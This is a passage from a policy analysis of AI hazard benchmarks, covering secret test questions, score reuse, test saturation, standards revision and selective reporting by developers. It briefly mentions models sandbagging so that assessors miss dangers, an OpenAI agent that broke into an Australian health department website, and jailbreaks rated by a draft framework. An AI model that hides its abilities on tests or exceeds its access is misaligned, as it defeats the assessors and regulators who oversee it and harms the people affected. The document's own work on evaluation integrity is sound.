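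In a hazard test, the visible data could be a practice set and the holdout could be the secret questions. A developer whose model did about equally well on both would simply get confirmation of that. With n secret questions, the number of queries Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with n, as long as the practice and secret results differ no more than roughly n² times. These are growth rates, not exact counts, but they mean that doubling the number of secret questions roughly quadruples how many times the results can differ before the guarantee fails.

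Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler and suits a ranking. It announces a new score only if that score beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best, so a competitor learns nothing from small lucky gains. With k submissions and n questions, the error in the best score is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). An ordinary ranking under attack can have an error of the order of √(k/n), which grows much faster with k. No method can get the error below the order of √(log k / n).

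The alternative is to write new questions for every round. Blum and Hardt's formulas give the number of questions needed for a 95% chance that the scores are within 10 points of the truth:

| Versions scored | New questions every time (total) | One set reused with the Ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 26,000 |
| 100 | 41,500 | 34,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.45 million | 51,000 |

The Ladder suits a competition with thousands of entries, but an assessor that tests ten versions a year would do better to write new questions. With a set of 600 questions, the Ladder's formula guarantees almost nothing, because it allows an error of nearly 40 points after 100 rounds.

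These guarantees cover the worst case, and real competitors often do much less damage. Blum and Hardt rescored the 1,785 valid submissions to a photo-rating competition and found little sign that anyone had fitted their entry to the hidden answers. The Ladder and the ordinary method produced nearly the same ranking. They suggest that people who check a hidden test only to see whether they have clearly improved are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

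Sharing the test among developers uses it up faster. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 analysis of the Ladder, found that the number of questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one competitor holds. Five developers that pooled what they learned would be like one competitor with five accounts, so they would need a test about five times as large.

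The Ladder would also need a change before anyone used it for hazard tests. The best result on a hazard test is the lowest, so if a developer's next version were more dangerous, the Ladder would repeat the old, lower score. The assessor should therefore always see the full score and limit only what it tells the developer. It could say only whether the model passed, much as *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes releasing only yes-or-no answers about scientific hypotheses. But a developer that learns only that its model failed will find it hard to fix the problem.

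### Four arrangements in use

Existing tests hide quite different things:

| Test | Questions | Criteria | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualChem | Hidden | Described in general terms | Published |
| AILuminate | A practice set is available, the official set is hidden | Published | Published |
| FrontierMath, at its launch | Mostly hidden from the public, but OpenAI had most of them | Published | Published |
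| White House framework | Classified | Confidential | No duty to publish |

DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. The company Scale AI released it in October 2026 with the US government's testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale's Max Fenkell said the data is withheld because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that the key was to use questions no model had seen.

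Outsiders can still learn a good deal from DualChem. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models averaged about 50% accuracy and the best reached about 67%. With a model's help, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry improved from about 32% to about 48%. Models often answered questions even after identifying a possible harmful use. Government experts helped decide the scope and question categories, and PhD-level reviewers checked the questions before Scale included them.

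But nobody outside can tell whether the best models stopped at 67% because the remaining questions were hard or because some answers in the key were wrong. Experts also vetted FrontierMath and still missed errors. Running DualChem on so many models has probably shown its questions to several developers' systems, so they may now be less secret. Scale keeps the key, so its independence matters too, and Meta, whose models such a test would judge, bought a 49% stake in the company in 2025.

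AILuminate comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. It measures how safely models respond to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, so it tests safeguards more than ability. Its first full version, in December 2024, had 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones. Comparing scores on the two sets is a simple way for the assessor to detect training against the test. Suppose a capability test had 600 practice questions and 600 hidden ones of the same difficulty, and a model scored 30% on the practice set and 45% on the hidden set. That gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance, since it is more than five times its standard error. The check fails if the developer has seen both sets.

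The dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics test, concerned a developer's access to the test problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the test, far ahead of earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only afterward that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, because its contract had prevented it from saying so earlier. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch AI was preparing, and had agreed verbally not to train on them.

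Epoch AI later tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. The public model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, and OpenAI may have used more computing time or a different selection of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise. But because the test was secret, the public was less informed than the company being tested. With a hazard test, a developer in OpenAI's position could check privately, before the official run, that its model failed the questions.

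### When the criteria are secret too

The White House framework for testing models' hacking abilities goes furthest toward secrecy. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The head of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has crossed it. Companies can voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a company took part. But Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

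Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. It argues that the government is choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies may release their products (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On October 30 the government replied that all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, were exempt from disclosure. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the government's claim that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that claim in the documents.

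Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a classified test keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. This is a strong argument for hiding the hacking tasks, but it seems much weaker for hiding what companies have to submit, who judges the results and how a company can object. The seven pages may contain sensitive technical details, but the government says it can't release even part of them.

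Hickok's main objection is that smaller companies and researchers can't know what the threshold is, how the government set it, or whether it applies the threshold consistently. Participating companies presumably learn how their own models did, and could gradually work out the threshold from those results. On a 100-point scale, seven well-chosen scores would be enough to locate it within one point, if the government said whether each score crossed it. Real models' scores wouldn't be so conveniently spaced, but each submission would still give a large developer information that a newcomer lacks.

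In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) makes the same complaint about the rules themselves. The large companies have read them, but the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. This exclusion matters less for now if Allen is right that the framework covers only models whose developers don't release their code, but it would matter a lot if the government later extended the rules to open models.

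Keeping test results secret for long is hard to justify. If a test finds that a model can break into a widely used program, the government has good reason to withhold the details until someone fixes the program, but it could publish the model's overall result at once. CAISI used to publish reports on how safely certain models performed, and the Associated Press reports that in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. For comparison, the Associated Press points to the government's car crash tests, whose data the road safety agency publishes.

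### What bank regulators hide

Since the financial crisis of 2008, the Federal Reserve has tested whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It publishes the hypothetical recession (the question) in advance and each bank's results afterward. But for years it withheld important details of the models it uses to predict losses on banks' loans (the scoring).

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) examines when a bank regulator should keep its stress-test model secret. If the regulator reveals the model, banks can invest heavily in assets whose risks it underestimates. If the regulator hides the model, banks may avoid loans that would benefit society for fear of failing the test. The regulator can reduce that fear by making the secret test easier, but the paper shows that revealing some information about the model can still be best, for instance if it isn't very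 costly for a bank to run short of capital.

A developer that knew every virology question could train its model against them, while one that knew nothing about the test might restrict all of virology for fear of failing. Secrecy is therefore most valuable where missing a danger would do the most harm, and biological weapons are the clearest case. But a regulator can reduce the fear of failing without revealing any questions by publishing which skills it tests, which score has consequences and what those consequences are.

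The Fed has also defended secrecy as a way to avoid shared blind spots. Its chairman Ben Bernanke warned in 2013 that banks might copy the Fed's models if they knew them, creating a "model monoculture" with a single point of failure. Secret questions could help in the same way with AI. A developer that can't see the official test has to build its own, and the two tests are then less likely to share flaws.

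The Fed has since moved toward disclosure. Banking groups sued it over the secrecy in December 2024, and in October 2025 it proposed publishing full documentation of its models and inviting public comment. Michael Barr, a member of its board, opposed the proposal and warned that it would make the tests easier for banks to game. Stress test results affect how much capital banks must hold, so the banks had a reason to sue and an argument that they deserved to know the rule. A secret AI test may be easier to defend while it is voluntary. If a failing score could block a product worth billions of dollars, developers would probably sue too, and a regulator that had published its criteria could defend its test in court much more easily.

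### What each compromise gives up

The simplest compromise is to publish the method and keep the questions private, as Scale did with DualChem. A few harmless sample questions help outsiders judge whether the test covers the right skills, but they can't check the answer key.

An assessor can also use some questions for a limited time and then replace them. This limits what developers can learn from earlier runs, but it takes money and experts' time. If each new set cost $0.4 million, METR's estimate for the Virology Capabilities Test, writing one for each of four new models would cost $1.6 million. Scores also become harder to compare over time, since a model may do worse only because the new questions are harder. Repeating some old questions in each set makes scores comparable, but developers have had the most chances to see those questions.

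Once a set of test questions is out of use, its owner can publish it. This works well for mathematics and programming, where outsiders can then find errors and correct past results, though a company may already have released a model based on a wrong score. It mostly doesn't work for weapons, because a recipe for growing a virus is just as dangerous after the test is retired.

A sealed commitment protects against an assessor that changes the test to suit the result. Before the run, the assessor puts the questions, the key and the pass mark into a file and publishes a short code calculated from it, called a cryptographic hash. The code reveals practically nothing about the contents, but changing even one character in the file would produce a different code. An inspector who later gets the file can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody altered the test. The file should include a long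 random number, because otherwise someone could discover a pass mark sealed on its own by trying every value from 0 to 100. Sealing a test takes almost no effort, but it proves only that the test stayed the same. It doesn't show that the test is good, that the key is correct or that the developer hadn't already seen the questions.

Someone has to check the hidden questions. An outside auditor could take a random sample, solve the questions without seeing the answer key, and publish how many answers disagreed with it. If 10% of the answers in the key were wrong, a sample of 30 questions would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor could still miss the error, and early reviewers of FrontierMath found far fewer errors than it contained. Each auditor could also leak the test, so there can be only a few, and the public has to trust people it didn't choose.

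Even so, audits are the best of these compromises for hazard tests, because only they can find a wrong answer without publishing it. They also work for classified tests, since an auditor can hold a security clearance. The White House framework could have used the Government Accountability Office, which already audits secret programs for Congress. Hickok notes that the June order gives the office no role and doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress.

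## Can standards be revised as fast as the models change?

Replacing secret questions stops developers from learning them, but the new questions also have to be harder, because models keep improving. Formal standards change slowly. The International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to publish a standard after it is proposed, and it reviews published standards at least every five years. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

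### How far models move during one revision

METR's time horizon is the most common measure of how fast models change. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that the model completes about half the time. If the horizon doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(n/T) in n months.

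Estimates of T vary. METR's first series gave about seven months for 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) then remeasured 14 models on a larger set of tasks and got 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR updated the series in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives 3.6 months, repeating a figure from The Information. Four months is a reasonable middle value.

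| Doubling time | Growth in three months | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (2019–2025) | 1.4-fold | 3.6-fold | 13-fold | 48-fold |
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold | 512-fold |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 1.8-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 2-fold | 17-fold | 300-fold | 5,000-fold |

The three-year figures are very uncertain. METR's 131-day estimate has a margin of error from 107 to 161 days, which implies anywhere from 110-fold to 1,200-fold growth over three years. The pace may also change. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that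 the chart exaggerates progress, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and OpenAI's horizons grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts.

A 512-fold longer horizon wouldn't make a model 512 times as dangerous. METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and success on longer software tasks is weak evidence of an ability to help grow a virus. It is more relevant to hacking. In that field, the *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) from ASD, Australia's signals intelligence agency, warns that assumptions about risk can become outdated in months.

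This growth makes it harder to write a test that lasts. Faisal reports that leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week. A test that should still be hard for models in a year needs tasks about eight times as long, so each person who supplies a human baseline would have to work for roughly two months. A test meant to last three years would require about ten years of work from each person. METR already has trouble with much shorter tasks. Its January suite had 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

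### How quickly tests have worn out

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The June correction explains part of the rise, but GPT-5.5 scored only 72.5% on the corrected version, so the models improved too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also claims a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, which therefore can't show whether the next model is better.

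METR's suite became too easy even faster. The January 2026 version had more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer as the original, but METR already described it as nearly saturated in its progress report for February. On May 8, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It published results from harder tasks on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The January suite could therefore measure the leading models for a little over three months, and results from harder tasks took another six. If horizons doubled every four months, they would have tripled in that gap. METR didn't need a committee's approval, so a standards body would probably be slower, though it might have more money.

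AI apparently cannot write the replacement tests yet. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A saturated hazard test errs toward caution at first, because every new model scores above the level that triggers safeguards. But the test is too easy to support a developer's claim that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one.

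### Revising only the parts that wear out

Most of a standard doesn't need to change every few months. Definitions, the duty to test and the reporting rules can form a stable core. Test sets, computing budgets and pass marks can go into annexes that a technical body replaces without reopening the rest. MLCommons (2026) similarly plans to revise the list of attack types in its jailbreak benchmark as new ones emerge, while keeping results comparable over time. Some procedures, such as raising a model's computing budget until its score levels off, can stay in the core because they don't need to be rewritten for new models.

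The technical body also needs to know when to replace an annex. Fixed review dates are predictable, and Hassabis has proposed quarterly updates, but a test can become too easy for the best models a week after its review. A saturation trigger would start work on a replacement whenever the best model got close to the test's limit. It would have to leave enough time to build the replacement, so if that takes six months, as METR's did, the body should start while the hardest tasks are still about three times as long as models can manage.

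An incident can also show that a test missed something, but only if somebody reports it. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian health department website on June 18, 2026, and OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. The government published the recommendations of its review on November 10, almost five months after the breach. A standard that relies on incidents to trigger revisions therefore needs a reporting deadline.

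A test with an expiry date lapses unless the standards body decides to renew it, so nobody has to make the case for dropping an old one. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a set of 1,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, now carries the label "Deprecated (as of January 2025)". In a binding standard, a test that expired before its replacement was ready would leave a gap. The safest rule during the gap would require developers to keep running the old test but forbid them to cite a reassuring result as evidence of safety.

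Legislators can't meet every quarter to approve virology test questions, so they would have to delegate the annexes to a technical body. They could let that body replace tests freely but require it to get their approval before accepting a higher level of danger.

### A rating scale with a moving zero point

A standard can also stay current by measuring against whatever is available at the time. The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, from November 2026, does this for jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards. It rates failures of safeguards against hacking, not the model's ability itself, but a capability threshold could work the same way. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from zero to three:

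| Score | What a zero means | What a three means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model is about as capable as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one specific action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of hacking |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
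| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, and it limits how far the other scores can move the rating up or down.

Suppose a jailbreak in 2026 gets a model to find a kind of software flaw that few other tools can find, and it scores two for capability gain. By 2028, anyone can download a model that finds the same flaws without a jailbreak. The old jailbreak now scores zero for gain, so its rating drops without a committee having to revise the standard, even though an attacker can do just as much with it as before. The lower rating makes sense for a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because fixing this one would no longer stop anyone.

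A baseline that rises with each new model is poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe to release. If each model gives attackers 10% more help than the best one already available, no single release looks serious, but after eight releases the help has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1). Developers also raise the baseline with their own releases. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology avoids this by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. A standard could require comparisons with both the latest models and a fixed baseline, to show how much one release adds and how much the total has grown.

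The Forum is taking comments on the draft until December 21 and advises against relying on it before then.

### Australia's plan to bind developers to updated standards

The Australian government announced a plan on November 10 that would legally require frontier developers operating in the country to "respond to updated standards and rules as technologies change", according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Developers would also have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and publish their safety frameworks. A new regulator could impose significant penalties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

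The government hasn't yet defined a frontier developer or set a starting date. It also hasn't said whether "respond" means that a developer must comply with each update or only explain why it hasn't. Australian regulations normally can't adopt future versions of an outside document unless the act behind them allows it, so Parliament would have to decide whether to allow it.

The law won't arrive quickly. The prime minister announced the planned AI standards in July, and Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the government expected to introduce a bill in early 2027, so Parliament would not start debating it until about half a year after the announcement. A duty to follow later updates to the standards is attractive because the government would have to go through this process only once.

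Australia may also update its standards by adopting changes made elsewhere. A parliamentary committee recommended aligning with international standards where appropriate, and suggested that companies training models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes (Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026)). This would save a small regulator a lot of work, but it would also give Australians less say over the rules and leave Australia exposed to any flaw in the shared tests.

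### What a revision does to old scores

When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though neither model had changed. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, progress since 2023 also looked faster, with time horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165.

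A correction in March 2026 moved the numbers again. METR fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person t hours, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 1, the model has a 50% chance on a 12-hour task and an 80% chance on a three-hour task. METR's software had mistakenly penalized high values of β, which made the curves too shallow. For the strongest models this pushed h up. When METR fixed the mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed less.

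If a law had required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 14 hours, a correction to the formula could have lowered a model's measured horizon from 15 hours in February to 12 in March. Its developer could then have removed the safeguards. A standard should therefore keep existing safeguards in place until the assessor reassesses the model.

Other choices matter even more than that mistake. Leaving out the tasks METR has published would cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about seven. METR thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. In a note on the method's limits, METR warns that many people overstate how precise the method is.

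Each revision is also a chance for a developer to argue for a version that makes its model look safer. It helps to change one thing at a time and publish the old and new results together. METR did much of this in January. It compared its old and new harnesses on the old tasks and found that two of five models did significantly better in the old harness. But it gave new values for only 14 of the 33 models in the original series, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A standard could require developers to keep old models available to the assessor for retesting.

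### Linking the scores of two versions

School examiners have a long-standing method for comparing tests from different years, which is to repeat some of the questions. Suppose a hazard test has 100 questions and its second version keeps 30 of them. Model A took only the first version, and model B took only the second:

| Model | Shared questions (30) | Other questions (70) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
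| A, on version 1 | 18 right | 42 right | 60% |
| B, on version 2 | 24 right | 31 right | 55% |

B's total is lower than A's, but B did better on the questions that both models answered, so the new questions must be harder. B's odds of getting a shared question right are 4 to 1 and A's are 1.5 to 1, so B's odds are about 2.7 times A's. If the same ratio holds for the 70 new questions, A would get about 16 of them right. Adding the 18 shared questions it got right, A would score about 34% on version 2.

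A pass mark of 60% on the first version thus corresponds to about 34% on the second. A regulator that kept the mark at 60% would not require safeguards for B, even though it had required them for A, which is less capable.

Thirty shared questions are too few to rely on, however, because the 20-point gap between the models on them has a standard error of about 12 points, so luck could explain a good part of it. The assessor could put more questions in both versions, or run several models on both. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index extends the idea to whole benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from enough other models link those benchmarks.

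Errors also build up from one version to the next. If each link between versions has an independent standard error of 5 points, the error after n links is 5 × √n points. Quarterly revisions would bring it to 10 points after one year and 17 after three, compared with 9 after three years of yearly revisions. Frequent revision keeps a test useful for new models but makes comparisons with old ones less reliable. Keeping a few questions in every version would help, but only until developers learn them or every model answers them correctly.

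### Who can keep up with constant revision?

Every revision adds a fixed cost, which would burden small developers most. If adapting to a new version cost $250,000, quarterly revisions would take 2% of the revenue of a developer earning $50 million a year. Developers avoid most of this cost if an outside body runs the shared tests, because they then only have to provide access to their models.

Developers of any size could complain that they can't plan if the test might change a week before release, after they have spent months preparing a model. The standard could hold each model to the version in force two months before its release, except in emergencies. With quarterly revisions, the test would then be at most five months old at release, and time horizons would have grown about 2.4-fold in that time. This lag seems acceptable in exchange for predictable rules, since a three-year-old test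 would be much further behind.

I find the worry about influence harder to answer fully. Google can send someone to every meeting, but a university researcher probably can't comment on four revisions a year for free. The jailbreak framework shows how few people may do the early drafting. Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had published an early draft of a similar framework in July after working on it with its partners in a security project. Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that Anthropic had shaped the Forum's version, and the two may be similar only because both groups had the same problem to solve.

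Paying independent members for their time would help, as would setting triggers for revisions in advance so that members don't choose the timing. Companies could still weaken a test a little at each revision, and few outsiders would notice. Publishing how scores convert between versions would make this much harder, because anyone could check whether the new pass mark allowed a more dangerous model than the old one did.

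## Which concern outweighs the others, and under what conditions

Supporters and critics of standardized testing fear the same outcome, a dangerous model that everyone believes is safe. They disagree about whether the most likely cause is a developer that picks a favorable test, a flaw that many tests share, or a test that developers have learned to beat. Hypothetical numbers for each cause help show when one matters more than the others.

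### Four arrangements in an illustrative model

Suppose, as in the earlier example of several tests on one model, that each test misses 20% of dangerous models. A flaw common to all the tests makes them miss the same 10%, and each test independently misses 1/9 of the rest. Each test also raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless models, independently of the other tests. None of these figures comes from real tests.

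If a developer runs three tests and publishes only the most reassuring result, the danger goes unreported unless all three tests detect it. All three detect it 63% of the time (0.9 × (8/9)³), so it goes unreported 37% of the time. If the developer must publish all three results and one detection is enough to report the danger, it goes unreported only when all three tests miss it, about 10% of the time.

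| Arrangement | Dangerous models unreported | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The developer picks the best of three results | 37% | About 0.01% |
| One common test | 20% | 5% |
| The common test plus one separate test; either can raise the alarm | 11% | 9.8% |
| Three results, all published; any can raise the alarm | 10% | 14.3% |

On these numbers, selective reporting does the most harm. Making the developer publish three results it already has cuts the miss rate from 37% to 10%, while replacing its tests with one common test cuts it only to 20%. Shared flaws are the second-largest concern, because they keep the miss rate from falling below 10% however many tests the developer runs.

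False alarms limit how many tests are worth adding. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous. Adding a separate test to the common one catches about 0.9 more dangerous models and flags about 4.3 more harmless ones, or roughly five false alarms per extra catch. A third test adds about 40 false alarms per extra catch, unless its weaknesses differ from those of the other two.

If developers learn to beat the common test and its miss rate rises above 37%, the ranking reverses and free choice does better. That comparison is biased toward free choice because it assumes that developers haven't also adapted to their own tests. Using a separate test alongside the common one makes the assessment much less vulnerable to adaptation. Even if the common test became useless, the pair would miss no more than 20%, because the separate test would still work. This holds only if the developer can neither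 choose the separate test nor prepare for it.

### The questions that would change the answer

| Question | Who gains from each answer | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How selectively do developers report? | Often: supporters of a common floor. Rarely: supporters of free choice. | Developers register each test before running it, and an outsider compares the register with what they publish |
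| How independent are separate tests? | Very: supporters of varied tests. Hardly: supporters of one good shared test. | Several assessors test the same models, including some that researchers trained to hide a known skill, and count the ones they all miss |
| How far can developers adapt to a known test? | Far: critics of common tests. Not far: supporters of common tests. | Assessors retest released models, without warning, on unseen tests of the same skill |
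| How fast do new versions arrive? | Faster than developers adapt: supporters of common tests. Slower: the middle position, which leaves the tests open. | Someone records how long each worn-out test stays in use |
| Who controls the test? | Independent people: supporters of common tests. The developers: critics of common tests. | Unseen tests show whether the common test overlooks more in the models of the companies that wrote it |
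| Does a result inform a decision or settle it? | Informs: supporters of shared tests, because a flaw does less damage. Settles: critics of shared tests, because developers have more reason to adapt. | Assessors check whether scores on known and unseen tests drift apart once release depends on the known one |

### How selective do developers have to be?

Real developers probably differ in how much they publish. Suppose some publish all three of their results and the rest publish only the best one. Free choice of tests then misses fewer dangerous models than a single common test, provided that no more than just over a third of developers publish only their best result.

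Nobody knows what share of developers already publish every result, but a regulator can require it without knowing. If all of them already do, the rule adds little work, and if none do, it lowers the miss rate by 27 percentage points. A developer can still get around the rule by trying a few questions informally and registering only the tests that look promising. An inspector could look for this by comparing the register with records of the developer's computing time.

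### What happens when separate assessors test one model

The best evidence on independence comes from joint exercises by a network of government institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found only three published exercises, the latest from July 2025, so none of them covers the newest models.

In a pilot exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on the same school mathematics problems. International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports scores of 96.4%, 94.8% and 89.9%. When the teams compared their code, they traced the differences to how their software extracted the answers and the limit on how much text the model could write. Singapore might never have noticed the problem if it had tested alone. Its corrected score was 96.2%, so more than 60% of the mistakes it had first attributed to the model came from the setup.

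Scores on a reading test ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%. The American team had put more work into its prompts, and this time there was no bug to fix. Assessors can correct mistakes by comparing code, but they can't use that comparison to settle how much effort they should put into a test.

In the July 2025 exercise on hacking, British, European and Australian teams ran two open models, changing one setting at a time. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the choice of test mattered far more than anything else. The models solved about 8% and 11% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges, but 57% and 68% of those in the easier Intercode. Changes to the prompts or tools had no significant effect overall. Both models would have been well under a regulatory limit of 50% on Cybench and over it on Intercode.

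The institutes also shared a testing environment that may have been flawed. An automated scan of the records flagged failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 hard Intercode tasks, but in very few easy ones. Some tasks may have been hard only because the environment cut the model off from something it needed. Comparing the institutes' scores wouldn't reveal this, because they all used the same environment.

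Graders can disagree as much as tests do. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several automatic evaluators on the same 2,160 agent runs. The benchmark's own scoring program and a language-model judge, which people often use interchangeably, reached the same verdict on only 56.2% of the runs. When the judge graded a run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. A standard that required this judge would produce very consistent results, but that consistency would not be evidence that the results were correct.

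Separate assessors can find each other's mistakes, but if they run the same tests in the same environment, they don't provide the independence in the illustrative model. The limited access that Charnock and colleagues describe could also make them all miss the same dangers, such as sandbagging. Common rules that guarantee deeper access would therefore make separate tests more independent.

### Retesting released models with unseen tests

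The closest thing to a blind retest so far is CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model. CAISI committed to a list of nine benchmarks, two of them private, before seeing any results. The model looked about as capable as an American model released eight months earlier, whereas on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, it looked comparable to American models released two months earlier.

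DeepSeek's model trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by more on unfamiliar material. It scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, which was five points behind, and 44% on PortBench, a private one, which was 16 points behind. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test, which makes a setup error less likely.

This doesn't show why the results differ. DeepSeek may have trained on the public tests or reported only the ones that suited it, or its model may simply be worse at the skills the private tests measure. CAISI also belongs to a government that sees China as a rival in AI. DeepSeek wanted high scores, but a developer adapting to a hazard test wants low ones, so the warning sign would be a model that does badly on the known virology questions and well on unseen ones.

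The same design would work for hazard tests. An assessor could take released models that the common test had cleared, test them on new tasks that need the same skills, and count how many of them the new tasks flag. Comparing the counts from year to year would show whether the common test was getting worse.

### Replacement and control

Replacing a common test regularly matters because adaptation to it takes time. Suppose the test starts with a miss rate of 20%, and adaptation adds two percentage points every month. The test becomes worse than free choice after about eight and a half months. If a new version arrives every six months, the miss rate never exceeds 32%. With yearly versions, the test would be worse than free choice for about the last three and a half months of each year.

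Who controls a common test affects its initial miss rate. If the companies that write the test make it so easy that it misses 40% of dangerous models, it is worse from the first day than letting developers choose their own tests. In that case the critics are right even if developers never adapt to the test. Blind retests could detect this problem too, if the assessor reported results for the companies on the drafting committee separately from everyone else's.

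### A pass mark or a piece of evidence?

If a test has a pass mark, the score alone determines whether a model can be sold. Without one, someone weighs the score alongside other evidence. Demis Hassabis proposes starting without a pass mark and adding one later. According to TechCentral, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the method had proved effective, they would have to pass it to enter the American market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

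Treating test results as information for a reviewer reduces false alarms but introduces human error. Suppose a reviewer examines every alarm from a common test and one separate test, and dismisses 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones. Then 2% of harmless models stay flagged, compared with 9.8% if every alarm were final. But the share of dangerous models that get through rises from 11% to 20%, which is no better than one common test with an automatic rule.

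If the reviewer wrongly dismisses 30% of the real alarms, the share reaches 38%, slightly worse than when developers pick their best result. A company's own staff might well be that lenient when a product is waiting to launch. Who reviews the alarms therefore matters at least as much as which tests raise them.

One compromise is to make a common test binding only when it indicates a dangerous capability. The model must then get safeguards or further testing. A model that passes gets no certificate, because a test can establish only a lower bound on ability. This also limits the damage from a flawed test, since developers can't cite a pass as proof of safety. They would still want their models to pass, though, so some of the questions have to be new to them.

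If developers treat alarms responsibly, a binding rule adds little. A regulator could check whether they do by recording how often they release a model after an alarm without adding safeguards or explaining the decision.

### Proposals for a common core with separate testers

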